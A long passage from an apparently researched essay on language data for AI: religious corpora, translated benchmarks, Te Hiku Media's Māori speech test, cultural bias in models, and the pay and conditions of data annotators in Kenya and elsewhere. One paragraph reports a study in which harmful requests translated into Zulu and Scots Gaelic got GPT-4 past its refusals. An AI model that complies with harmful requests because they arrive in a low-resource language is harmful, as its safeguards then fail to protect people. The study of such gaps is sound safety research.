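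Religious text also teaches a model an unusual kind of language. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024) found such text in at least twelve of the papers it reviewed, and warns that its old-fashioned vocabulary prepares models badly for healthcare, education and commerce. Researchers can miss the problem if they also test on the Bible. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025), a study of Guinea-Bissau Creole, mentions a project that trained translation models on the Bible in more than 1,000 languages and tested them on other parts of the Bible. Its own experiments suggest that fairly little extra data can help, because adding just 300 everyday sentences to the religious training data substantially improved everyday translation.

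Some researchers refuse to use the Bible at all. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) excluded it from its data for Indigenous languages because of Christianity's part in colonial history, and used only works whose authors had agreed. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) reports that in Zoquipan, its first author's community in the Mexican state of Nayarit, Christians using a Bible translated by SIL set off an internal conflict. Developers who treat such a text as neutral data may be taking one side of a local dispute without knowing it.

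For many languages, however, excluding scripture would leave almost nothing to train on, and Christian speakers might reasonably object to outsiders removing part of their culture. The Ghanaian review makes the more practical recommendation to use religious text as a baseline or supplement, report how much of the data is religious, and look for news, government publications and transcripts of oral tradition.

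### Questions translated from English

Benchmarks can import knowledge in the same way. XQuAD tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a passage from English Wikipedia that professionals translated into other languages. Held and colleagues sorted the 47 source articles by region.

| Main subject of the article | Articles |
|---|---|
| North America | 13 |
| Europe | 11 |
| Asia | 2 |
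| Africa | 1 |
| Australia | 1 |
| Latin America | 1 |
| Middle East | 1 |
| No particular place | 17 |

Of the 30 articles about a place, 24 are about North America or Europe, and only one, on Kenya, is about Africa. Held's team also found that eight of the 12 tasks in XTREME, a popular collection of multilingual tests, use data translated from English.

Translation has an advantage, because developers can ask the same questions in every language and compare the scores. The harm in XQuAD's case is also smaller than the list of subjects suggests. Every answer is in the passage, so a system can answer a question about Super Bowl 50 without knowing anything about American football. Even so, developers learn how well a system reads translated prose about Denver and Carolina, not a Nigerian newspaper.

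The problem is worse in tests of general knowledge. MMLU, a large set of exam questions that developers have translated into many languages, tests what a model already knows. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had people review a sample of its questions. The reviewers judged that 28% required culturally specific knowledge, and that 84.9% of the questions requiring geographical knowledge were about North America or Europe. A model can therefore score higher on a Yorùbá translation of MMLU by learning more about the United States. This also affects training data, because Penedo's team chose their filters by benchmark scores. They acknowledge that translated tests have problems with what they call cultural alignment, and that they did not select tests for it.

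### Te Hiku Media's two tests

The most detailed case comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. It has broadcast interviews with elders since the 1990s to help revive the Māori language, and it wanted speech recognition to transcribe its archive. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024) audited the Māori part of an international speech benchmark and then built their own.

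The international benchmark, FLEURS, contains recordings of people reading aloud existing professional translations of English Wikipedia sentences into 101 languages. Te Hiku's staff marked the Māori sentences as they would a language student's work. They found beginners' grammar, English word order, and many misplaced macrons, such as *Ēngari* for *engari* ("but"). The translator had rendered the "heavy" in "heavy traffic" as *taumaha*, which describes something physically or emotionally heavy. There seemed to be only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language poorly, and some readings did not match the text. The sentences mentioned Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago.

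The station's benchmark, Te Taumata, consists mostly of interviews and conversations from the station's archive. Its most important part contains speech from four native speakers born before 1930, who grew up with little English at home. Other parts cover younger first-language speakers, people who learned Māori later, New Zealand English, and people who switch between the two languages. One person transcribed each recording, and a senior language expert checked the transcript.

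| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

These counts do not prove Duncan and colleagues' criticism that FLEURS has a limited vocabulary. FLEURS repeats its sentences, so it has only about 11,000 words of distinct text. Te Taumata has roughly eight times as much distinct text and three times as many different words, which is about what one would expect, since longer texts repeat common words more often. The case against FLEURS depends on its errors and subject matter, which anyone who knows the language can check because the recordings are public.

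The word error rate of Te Hiku's recogniser has fallen from 27% in the first version to 10%. The current version is small, with 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) compared with 1,550 million in the large versions of OpenAI's Whisper. But as the recogniser got better at transcribing the elders, its score on FLEURS got steadily worse, so a developer who had only FLEURS would have concluded that the project was failing.

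Duncan and colleagues suggest that this happened because FLEURS has no speakers like the elders. Another possible cause is that Te Hiku trained its recogniser on short conversational exchanges, while FLEURS consists of long sentences read aloud. Mistakes in the reference text may also matter. In a FLEURS sentence of average length, about 25 words, two misspellings in the reference can take eight percentage points off the score of a recogniser that spells the words correctly. The study does not separate these causes, and only the mistakes in the reference text would make the lower score wrong. If the recogniser did get worse at transcribing formal readings, the station gave up one ability for another. It accepted a similar trade within its own benchmark, where results for younger first-language speakers and bilingual speech fell slightly.

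Te Taumata has its own biases. It leans towards the dialect of the far north, and the bilingual part has ten men and three women because the recordings come from gatherings where men do most of the speaking. Te Hiku's recogniser also has an advantage on the test because its training data comes largely from the same archive. Outsiders cannot check the results because Te Hiku does not publish the benchmark, for the same reasons that it licenses its data restrictively. It does share tools and benchmarks with others working on Māori speech who contact it. The study is therefore better evidence that FLEURS is a poor test of Māori than that Te Hiku's recogniser works well for all Māori speakers.

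### From skewed data to skewed answers

Many critics assume that a model trained mostly on Western text will express Western views. Several experiments suggest that such models do so by default. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put ten questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

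The team then told the models to answer as a person from a particular country. With the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. For the rest, it did not help or made the match worse. The improvements show that the models had learned something about other people's values, and that their default answers depended partly on what the user asked for.

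However, surveys may be a poor way to measure a model's values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that leading models' answers changed considerably with the format of the question. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others, and instructions to take a cultural perspective had erratic effects. These results weaken the claims that models hold Western values and that a prompt can correct them.

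Studies of writing avoid some of these difficulties by measuring how a model affects the people who use it. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave 118 people in India and the United States short writing tasks in English about topics such as food and festivals. Only some participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. Indians accepted more of them (25%, against 19% for Americans) but saved less effort overall, partly because they had to correct more of what they accepted. Vashistha told Axios that models often describe all Indian food as "rich and aromatic and spicy", although regional cuisines differ in which spices they use and how much.

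The experiment shows that one model had this effect in one kind of task, but not that the training data caused it. Later training on sample answers and rankings can also change the views a model expresses. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after such training. The training improved performance in several languages, but created disparities between varieties of English and between opinions from different countries. A developer could therefore balance the web data and still produce a skewed model.

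Meta's speech project tested more directly whether content carries over from data to output. The team compared speech recognisers trained on the New Testament with others trained on different material, and found that the religious training raised the rate of words typical of scripture by only 0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that a model does not always reproduce the character of its data. But a recogniser has to transcribe what somebody said, which limits how biblical its output can be. The result may not apply to a chatbot composing a story in the same language, which has no such limit.

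Prompts and later training mostly change how a model uses what it has already learned. An instruction to write like a Nigerian may produce a more suitable greeting or a different opinion about family life. But an instruction can't retrieve one village's name for a medicinal plant if no text records it. These experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier, or versions since replaced, so the defaults may have changed, but newer models will still lack knowledge that nobody has written down.

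### Oral and private knowledge

Much of what people know has never been written down. In recordings, Te Hiku's elders talk about going to war and about forgotten plants that people once used to treat pain. Speech recognition can turn hours of these recordings into text that their grandchildren can search. But text is also much easier than audio for strangers to copy and use to train AI models, which could spread the knowledge far beyond the family.

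Some people want to keep their knowledge out of the data. Ifá, the Yorùbá system of divination, has 256 groups of verses, which its priests spend years memorising. Scholars have published many of the verses, but priests keep some of their knowledge for initiates. A priest is not wronged as a knower when a model cannot repeat what he has withheld, because he has decided for himself whom to teach. Treating his decision as a gap in the data to be filled would be closer to an injustice. Held and colleagues note that many communities do not want digital archives or technology for their languages, especially under outsiders' control.

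Communities do not always withhold knowledge freely. The philosopher Kristie Dotson uses the term "testimonial smothering" for when speakers hold back because their audience seems unable or unwilling to understand. A community might gladly record its medical knowledge for a university it trusted, but refuse because earlier researchers misused what they learned. Its refusal is a reasonable response to a situation that others created. The knowledge is missing because of a past wrong, though copying it without permission now would be another wrong. Members of a community can also disagree. A young woman who grew up in a city may want to learn from a model what her elders would rather teach in person, and she loses something if they refuse.

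Pine advises communities to consider restricting public access to some or all of their language data. This helps keep knowledge private but does less to prevent false information, because a model can produce an answer without having learned from reliable data. Pine describes people selling AI-generated vocabulary books for Indigenous languages through Amazon and similar sites. The books are full of false information and credited to authors who do not exist. Such errors do more damage where few fluent speakers remain to correct them. A community that keeps its recordings private therefore still depends on developers to build models that flag languages they cannot handle reliably.

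## Who annotates the data, and on what terms

Te Hiku Media's transcripts come from Māori speakers working on their own station's archive. By contrast, many of the people who label text and rank answers for commercial chatbots work for a contractor in another country, under guidelines that the AI company wrote, and some don't know which company that is.

### The work and the chain of companies

Labellers read a passage and choose a category for it, such as "hate speech" or "harmless", from a list. Other annotators rank replies to the same request, and those who worked on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine at a time. Transcribers write down recordings, and a Yorùbá transcriber has to hear the pitch of each vowel and type accents that many fluent speakers never learned to write. Translators often work on benchmarks, turning English test questions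 into their own language.

An AI company can hire annotators itself, but it often pays a contractor or an online platform instead. The AI company supplies the text and the guidelines. The contractor recruits the workers, sets their pay and targets, and provides an office and any counselling. When something goes wrong, the AI company can blame the contractor for setting the daily target, and the contractor can blame the AI company for choosing the text and limiting the price.

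### Labelling abuse for OpenAI

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers in Nairobi.

GPT-3 had learned from web text and often produced violent or racist remarks. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could catch such text in ChatGPT's replies and remove it from future training data. To build one, it needed examples that people had labelled. About three dozen Kenyans did this labelling, so their judgements helped decide which of other people's writing later models would learn from.

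The workers were in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages they labelled ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Sama disputed several parts of the workers' account.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| OpenAI's hourly rate divided by that pay | 6.3 to 9.5 | 3.3 to 8.6 |
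| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Perrigo describes as six to nine times what the workers took home. The workers' figures are after tax, and Sama said the rate also covered its buildings, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the ratio doesn't measure Sama's profit margin. At the top of Sama's pay range the ratio would be about three, but the company declined to say which jobs paid that much. Most of the workers were junior "agents" on a basic salary of $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was so explicit.

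An agent labelling 250 passages a shift would have had just over two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight at Sama's figure of 70. This difference matters for the quality of the labels as well as for the workers. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence when the victim's consent became ambiguous partway through, and no reply appears in the document where she asked.

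All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. "That was torture," he said. Two said Sama offered them only group counselling; Sama said this was incorrect. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty. Four interviews can't show how common the harm was among the three dozen workers, but others have since spoken publicly, including Richard Mathenge, who told TIME about the months he and his colleagues spent classifying such text.

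Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said it did so because OpenAI's instructions for a separate pilot project had come to include illegal categories of image. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. The four workers said managers gave them another reason, which was that TIME had published an investigation of Sama's work for Facebook that month. Most of the team moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and the rest lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

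### The cases against Meta

Nobody appears to have sued OpenAI in Kenya over this work. The Kenyan lawsuits concern people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, a different job from preparing training data. But they raise a question that applies equally to annotators, namely whether a foreign client can be legally responsible for a contractor's employees.

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moved to Nairobi to work for Sama, led an attempt to form a union there in 2019. Sama dismissed him, saying he had bullied and coerced colleagues. His dismissal letter also said he had put the company's relationship with Facebook at great risk, according to Vota's *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (2026). Motaung sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, in 2022. A larger group of moderators sued in 2023, after Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. Foxglove, a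 British nonprofit that supports both cases, says the companies fired the entire workforce and effectively blacklisted them from working for Majorel. Between them, the two suits allege human trafficking, unfair dismissal and union busting, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). According to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, some of the moderators told the Associated Press they had watched horrific content for eight hours a day for $414 a month, while Meta and Sama defended their employment practices.

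Meta argued that Kenya's labour court had no power over a foreign company, and that Meta had never employed the moderators. The court rejected the first argument in April 2023. In June it ruled that Meta was the moderators' "principal" employer, as DW reported. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to go to trial. After another postponement in February 2026, the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators in April, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026).

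The dispute continued after that ruling. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) covers a further suit, for roughly $28 million. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). The same month, TIME (2026) reported that Sama was going into liquidation. If Sama has little money left, Meta's liability will matter even more to the claimants.

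Workers have also organised outside the courts. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on material for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union. In December 2024 Kenya's President William Ruto told a public meeting that his government was changing the law to protect outsourcing companies from workers' lawsuits, because he wanted the jobs.

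### Low pay and exploitation

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer stressed in *Exploitation* (1996) that the victim may agree to the deal and even gain from it. One of his examples is a 1903 English court case in which the master of a tug offered the captain of a ship in danger "£1,000 or no rope". The captain accepted and the tug saved the ship, but the court cut the payment to £200.

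Exploitation and low pay can occur separately. A volunteer-run radio station in Ibadan that can afford only a small fee for transcripts pays badly but exploits no one. A rich company can pay an annotator well and still exploit her by hiding, until she has signed, that she will spend her days reading about child abuse.

One way to describe a mutually beneficial deal is to ask how much of the gain goes to the worker:

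worker's share = (w − a) / (v − a)

Here *w* is her wage, *a* is what she could earn elsewhere, and *v* is the most the buyer would pay for the work after covering its other costs. Suppose she could earn $0.80 an hour in another job, her labels are worth $8.80 an hour, and she gets $1.60. The deal creates a gain of $8.00 an hour, of which she receives $0.80, or 10%. Both sides are better off with the deal. The formula doesn't determine whether 10% is fair, and outsiders don't know *v* for any real contract.

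Wertheimer considers a price fair if it is what a competitive market would produce, where nobody can profit from one person's particular desperation. By this standard, Sama's wages may have been fair, because Nairobi has many educated young people looking for work, so even a competitive wage there could be low. Jeremy Snyder, another philosopher, argues instead that an employer who takes up someone's whole working life owes her enough to live on decently, so the same wage could meet one standard and fail the other.

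OpenAI could have afforded to pay the workers more. An extra $1.50 an hour would have roughly doubled most of their pay. For 36 people working 45 hours a week, it would have cost about $10,500 a month before tax. When Perrigo's article appeared, OpenAI was discussing an investment that would value it at $29 billion. Being able to pay more does not by itself create a duty to do so, but it means OpenAI could not justify these wages by claiming that the work was viable only at that rate.

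The charge of exploitation is stronger when it is based on the harm to the workers. If their account of the quotas and the counselling is right, they faced a serious risk that better conditions could have reduced at modest cost. Some may even have ended up worse off than if they had never taken the job, in which case the deal did not benefit both sides.

### Better than the alternatives

The best evidence for the defence comes from a randomised trial that the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar ran with Sama. According to Vota, they studied 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for the company's training course. Those who received the training and a referral to Sama's offices earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, and their unemployment rate was ten percentage points lower. Among women, the gain in earnings was 60%. The trial compared people with and without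 a referral, so the gain for those Sama hired was probably larger.

Atkin and Schoar's figures, cited by Vota, put the value of a job at Sama's offices at around $301 a month including benefits, two and a half times the legal minimum for formal work in Kenya. Perrigo, by contrast, reports that an agent earned $1.32 an hour, less than the $1.52 minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi. Kenya has no single minimum wage, and the two comparisons use different ones. Atkin and Schoar's figure implies a minimum of about $120 a month, while the receptionist's comes to about $296 for a 45-hour week, only slightly less than the $301 that they report. The receptionist seems the closer comparison for an English-speaking office worker in the capital, although the receptionist's minimum is presumably before tax and the agents' pay is after tax.

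The trial covered Sama's jobs in general, so it can't show whether $70 a month was enough pay for reading about sexual abuse. One of its findings also supports the critics. Applicants who took the same course without a referral earned no more than the comparison group two and a half years later, so the benefit came from getting the job, not from the training. When good jobs are that scarce, workers can choose one freely and still have little power to bargain over its terms.

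Defenders such as the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, writing about sweatshops, reply that taking away a job a poor worker has chosen usually leaves her worse off. The agents who protested when Sama cancelled OpenAI's contract would probably agree. This is a good reason not to boycott the work, but a weak reason not to pay more for it or reduce the harm, unless better terms would lead the client to take the work elsewhere.

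Non-disclosure agreements further weaken the claim of free choice. Annotators barred from discussing the job can't easily warn applicants, compare pay with workers at other contractors or tell a future employer what they did. OpenAI also does not name its contractors. The four people who spoke to Perrigo did so anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

Secrecy also makes outside research difficult. In 2024 the sociologist Milagros Miceli and colleagues launched the Data Workers' Inquiry, which deals with this by paying data workers to investigate their own workplaces. Fifteen workers, from countries including Kenya, Venezuela, Brazil and Germany, published the first set of essays, films and zines. They are not a representative sample, and people with grievances are probably more likely to take part, but they report on things that payslips don't show. One Kenyan inquiry examines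 what happened after Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, closed to workers in Kenya in March 2024 with almost no warning.

Sama's own workers later lost their jobs almost as suddenly. In February 2026 some of them told Swedish newspapers about having to label intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract, and Sama gave 1,108 people six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama said it had tried to keep the work. These workers labelled video, but language annotators also depend on single clients. Vota points out that the trial took place while Sama was hiring, so it could not measure what happens when over a thousand people with the same skills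 look for work at once.

### Outsourcing and empire

To call data annotation colonial, critics have to show that colonial history affects who does the work or on what terms. A Californian firm paying less in Nairobi than in San Francisco doesn't show this, because companies move all sorts of work to places with lower wages.

Annotation is also poorly paid outside former colonies. In 2018 Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the American minimum wage of $7.25, although most of the site's workers live in the United States. Chinese companies send much of their annotation to poorer inland provinces such as Guizhou. Many Venezuelans took up data work, mostly labelling images, when their economy collapsed in the late 2010s, and the timing suggests that the cause was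 the crisis rather than Spanish rule.

Language work, however, depends on which languages workers know, and empire had a lasting influence on that. Kenyans can label English text for OpenAI because British rule made English a language of government and schooling, and independent Kenya kept it. The Malagasy workers whom Le Ludec studied prepare data for French companies, and they know French for a similar reason. In the Philippines, where Remotasks had thousands of workers, English spread through schools set up under American rule.

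Finland has no such link. Hardly anyone in a poor country speaks Finnish, so when a start-up called Metroc needed people to label Finnish text in 2023, it used prisoners. *Wired* reported that they earned €1.54 an hour, about as much as the agents in Nairobi. The prisoners' low pay has nothing to do with colonialism, but a company that needs English or French can find cheap labour abroad much more easily than one that needs Finnish.

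Poverty and weak bargaining power explain the wages better than colonial history does, although colonial rule contributed to the poverty. Colonial history helps explain which poor countries get the language work, but it explains less about who profits, since Kenya was a British colony and Sama's clients were American. Quijano's concept of coloniality fits this better than colonialism, because the language hierarchy left by British rule is also useful to companies from other countries.

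### A shortage of annotators for African languages

African languages have too few qualified annotators, whereas English annotation jobs attract too many applicants. Marivate, a South African computer scientist who has long worked on these languages, describes an annotation scarcity paradox in which developers can build and enlarge models much faster than they can find people qualified to judge them.

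The shortage has become worse as models have improved. Software could check an older classifier's label against an answer key, but a person has to judge whether a chatbot's paragraph in Yorùbá is fluent, true, safe and culturally appropriate. Tens of millions of people speak Yorùbá, but far fewer can write its accents correctly, know the subject of the text and have time for the work. Marivate finds that the work has fallen on a small group of multilingual academics.

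Some early projects had only one annotator per language, which means that nobody could measure how reliable the labels were. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here *pₒ* is how often two annotators agree and *pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two people check Yorùbá comments for abuse, each marks 10% as abusive, and they agree on 90%. They would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44, which is moderate at best. A developer who used a single annotator would never discover this problem.

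Other regions have similar gaps. Marivate counts 36 of Southeast Asia's roughly 1,300 Indigenous languages in the region's main collection, 29 of about 800 in a South Asian benchmark, and fewer than 25 of over 1,000 in benchmarks for the Americas. These figures measure coverage, which also depends on money and interest, so they do not directly show how many qualified people there are.

Marivate says researchers often ask communities for intensive annotation without offering matching money, recognition or control over the result, even though a shortage of skilled workers normally raises their pay. This is probably because few buyers have much to spend. Academics on small grants pay for much of the work on African languages, and companies expect little revenue from these languages. If so, skilled annotators are scarce partly because there are too few paid jobs. A Yorùbá teacher who could do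 the work well has little reason to train for it if the next project is unpaid.

### Credit and ownership

Contracts normally give the client all rights in the labels, so annotators have no share in a model's later earnings. They are rarely listed as authors either. The InstructGPT paper, unusually, thanks some 40 annotators by name, but none of them is among its 20 authors. Masakhane went further in 2020 by listing the translators and evaluators of its African-language data as co-authors. Other projects have tried paying royalties and guaranteed rates.

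The usual defence for leaving annotators off a paper is that authorship is for people who design the study, which is reasonable for routine labelling but much less so when the annotator supplies the expertise. A fluent speaker may, for example, decide how to spell a word that no dictionary lists, while the researcher named first on the paper can't read the language. Authorship could also help that speaker get a grant or a place on a doctoral programme.

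Some annotators may not want to be credited by name, such as someone who spent months reading about rape for a dataset. Better pay also does not settle who should own the resulting data, as Māori speakers made clear when a data company offered them $45 an hour for recordings.

### Experts and machine feedback

Annotation work has shifted toward specialists as models have learned to do the simpler tasks. In 2025 contractors such as Mercor and Surge AI recruited doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write difficult questions and mark the answers. Mercor said it paid more than $85 an hour on average, over 40 times the hourly take-home pay of Sama's senior staff in 2022. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would hire far more specialists.

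More of the feedback also comes from models and automatic checks, which don't require workers in places like Nairobi to read thousands of disturbing passages. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is less harmful. Developers can also train models on mathematics and code by automatically checking whether the answer is right or the program runs.

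These changes could spare people a great deal of harm, but they also remove the income that the agents did not want to lose. The new specialist jobs mostly require degrees and professional licences that employers in rich countries recognise. Some Kenyan doctors and lawyers will find this work, but it is unlikely to replace thousands of entry-level jobs.

Machine feedback is harder to justify for African languages. A model that writes poor Yorùbá is probably also a poor judge of Yorùbá, so developers need qualified speakers to evaluate it. Those speakers should be among the best-paid annotators by the logic of the expert market, but so far the high rates have gone to expertise that large customers will pay for.

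### Whether annotators gave chatbots their style

In April 2024 the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern suggested that chatbots write the way they do partly because of African annotators. ChatGPT was known for overusing "delve", a word Hern noted is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. Kobak and colleagues found that "delves" appeared in biomedical abstracts in early 2024 about 25 times as often as expected from earlier trends. If Hern is right, the English of low-paid workers has shaped a product that now influences how people write around the world.

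The mechanism is plausible. From annotators' rankings, developers train a second model to give each answer a reward, *r*, so that:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A slight preference among annotators can become a noticeable habit in a chatbot. Suppose annotators choose an answer containing "delve" 55% of the time over an otherwise identical answer without it. The difference in reward is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.2. Developers train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty, β, for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of using the word by e^(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, that is a factor of 7.4, so a word that used to appear in 1% of answers would appear in about 7%.

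The evidence that the preference was African is much weaker. Sama's workers in Nairobi labelled harmful passages, and nothing in Perrigo's account indicates that they ranked or wrote ChatGPT's answers. Among the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). One was Zimbabwean, and none reported being Nigerian or Kenyan. Other annotators may have worked on the later models that overused "delve", but OpenAI has not said who they were.

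Juzek and Ward tested several explanations for why language models overuse 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". They found no evidence that the models' design or original training data was responsible. Their comparison of models suggested that human feedback played a part. But when they asked people to choose between texts, the participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words. In a 2025 follow-up, participants who imitated the annotators' task tended to prefer texts with certain overused words. Both studies implicate human feedback in general, but neither shows that annotators from any one country caused the overuse.

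The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' offers another explanation for the resemblance. In a 2025 essay, he describes how Kenyan schools, following a British model, rewarded pupils for formal vocabulary and carefully balanced sentences. Chatbots also learned from large amounts of formal English, which may be why they sound like Kenyan graduates. On this account, the annotators need not have influenced the style. Because of the resemblance, readers now accuse Kenyans of using ChatGPT when they write as their teachers taught them.

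To test these explanations, researchers could give annotators in Nigeria, Kenya, the Philippines and the United States the same pairs of answers, with the two answers in each pair differing by only a few words, and then train one model on each group's choices. If only the models trained on Nigerian or Kenyan choices began to overuse "delve", Hern would be right. If all of them did, the overuse would probably come from what people in general reward when they compare answers quickly.

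## Whether collecting more languages helps their speakers

People would disagree about whether to collect more languages even if companies paid every annotator well. Teams at Meta and Google are gathering speech and text in hundreds of small languages so that speakers can use software without switching to English or French. Bird, a linguist and computer scientist in northern Australia, spent decades building tools for such languages and now thinks most of them need a different kind of help.

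### What people lose without software in their language

Reuters reported in 2018 that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 spoke Burmese, a language with more than 30 million speakers. Facebook's translation software turned a Burmese post that told people to kill Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow. Better software could have helped Facebook find and remove posts that encouraged violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, though it would not have stopped the army from driving about 700,000 of them out of Myanmar in 2017.

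Chatbots have also been easier to misuse in languages with little training data. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into such languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with under 1% in English. Newer models probably refuse such requests more often.

People also go without ordinary services when their devices don't recognise their language. The farmer near Ibadan who speaks only Yorùbá could ask a phone about a crop disease if it recognised his speech, whether or not he can read. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) report in *Omnilingual ASR* that health workers in Nigeria already use Meta's speech recogniser to transcribe Hausa in community clinics. They accept that outsiders can do harm by collecting a language carelessly, but argue that not collecting it also harms people,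 because recordings of elders remain unsearchable and young people turn to languages that work on their phones.

The case for publishing the data is that other people can build on it. A developer in Lagos can adapt an open corpus without asking Google for permission. Meta has also released a version of its speech recogniser small enough for low-power devices.

### What the large programmes can do so far

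Meta's No Language Left Behind project extended machine translation to 200 languages in 2022. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that accepts text in 1,600. By the team's count, it raises the number of languages that models "understand sufficiently well" from about 200 to over 400, so roughly three-quarters of the 1,600 still fall short. Models are worse at writing a language than at reading it. The new system can write about 1,200 languages with what the team calls "non-trivial performance", a low bar. To test so many languages, the team had to use Bible translations.

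Meta's speech recogniser, released in November 2025, also covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier recogniser supported. Keren's team measured its character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts letters, and found it was 10% or less in 78% of the 1,570 languages in one comparison. Accuracy depended heavily on how much transcribed speech the team had for training.

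| Training data per language | Languages | Error rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 36% |

Many of the best speech recognition results are on recordings of people reading scripture aloud. On a test of 1,143 languages, most of it religious recordings, the error rate was 1.9%. Meta also paid speakers of more than 300 languages to talk freely about everyday questions. The team tested the recogniser on speech from this collection and a related new one, in languages that its other training data didn't cover. Adding the new collections to the training data cut the share of characters it got wrong from 47% to 22.6%.

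Google's main African speech collection is smaller but more natural. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes 14,100 hours of speech in 27 languages, about 2,340 of them transcribed. Universities and other organisations in Africa led the collection between 2021 and 2024 and own the recordings. For speech recognition, 5,021 people described pictures in their own words in 19 of the languages. Training on this data reduced the average word error rate of OpenAI's Whisper from 123% to 51%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. The best of the three models tested still had an average error rate of 42%, and 76% in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana.

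Google's figures also help to interpret Meta's, because a single wrong letter spoils a word. If each letter has an independent chance *c* of being wrong, then for words of *L* letters:

share of wrong words = 1 − (1 − c)^L

If each character had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 41% of five-letter words would contain a mistake. Real mistakes cluster, so the true share is usually lower. In Google's tests, models that got 12% to 21% of characters wrong got 42% to 51% of words wrong. Meta's 10% threshold is therefore probably good enough for searching an archive but risky for a patient's medical record.

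Google's collection includes Yorùbá only in its studio recordings for synthetic voices. These recordings can help a phone speak to a farmer near Ibadan, but they are of little use for transcribing his reply.

*Building Data Infrastructure for Low-Resource Languages* (Luger, Mosquera-Gómez et al., 2025) presents a corpus of untranscribed speech from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The corpus has 821,000 hours in at least 89 languages, though TechCrunch reported when it was released that most of it is American English. The paper also describes a partnership between MLCommons and Common Crawl to find more web pages in small languages. Staff from both organisations worked on *CommonLID*, a test of language identification that covers 109 language varieties, 78 of them with at least 100 labelled lines. Because it is designed for testing, it adds little text for training models.

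### Bird's case against "zero resources"

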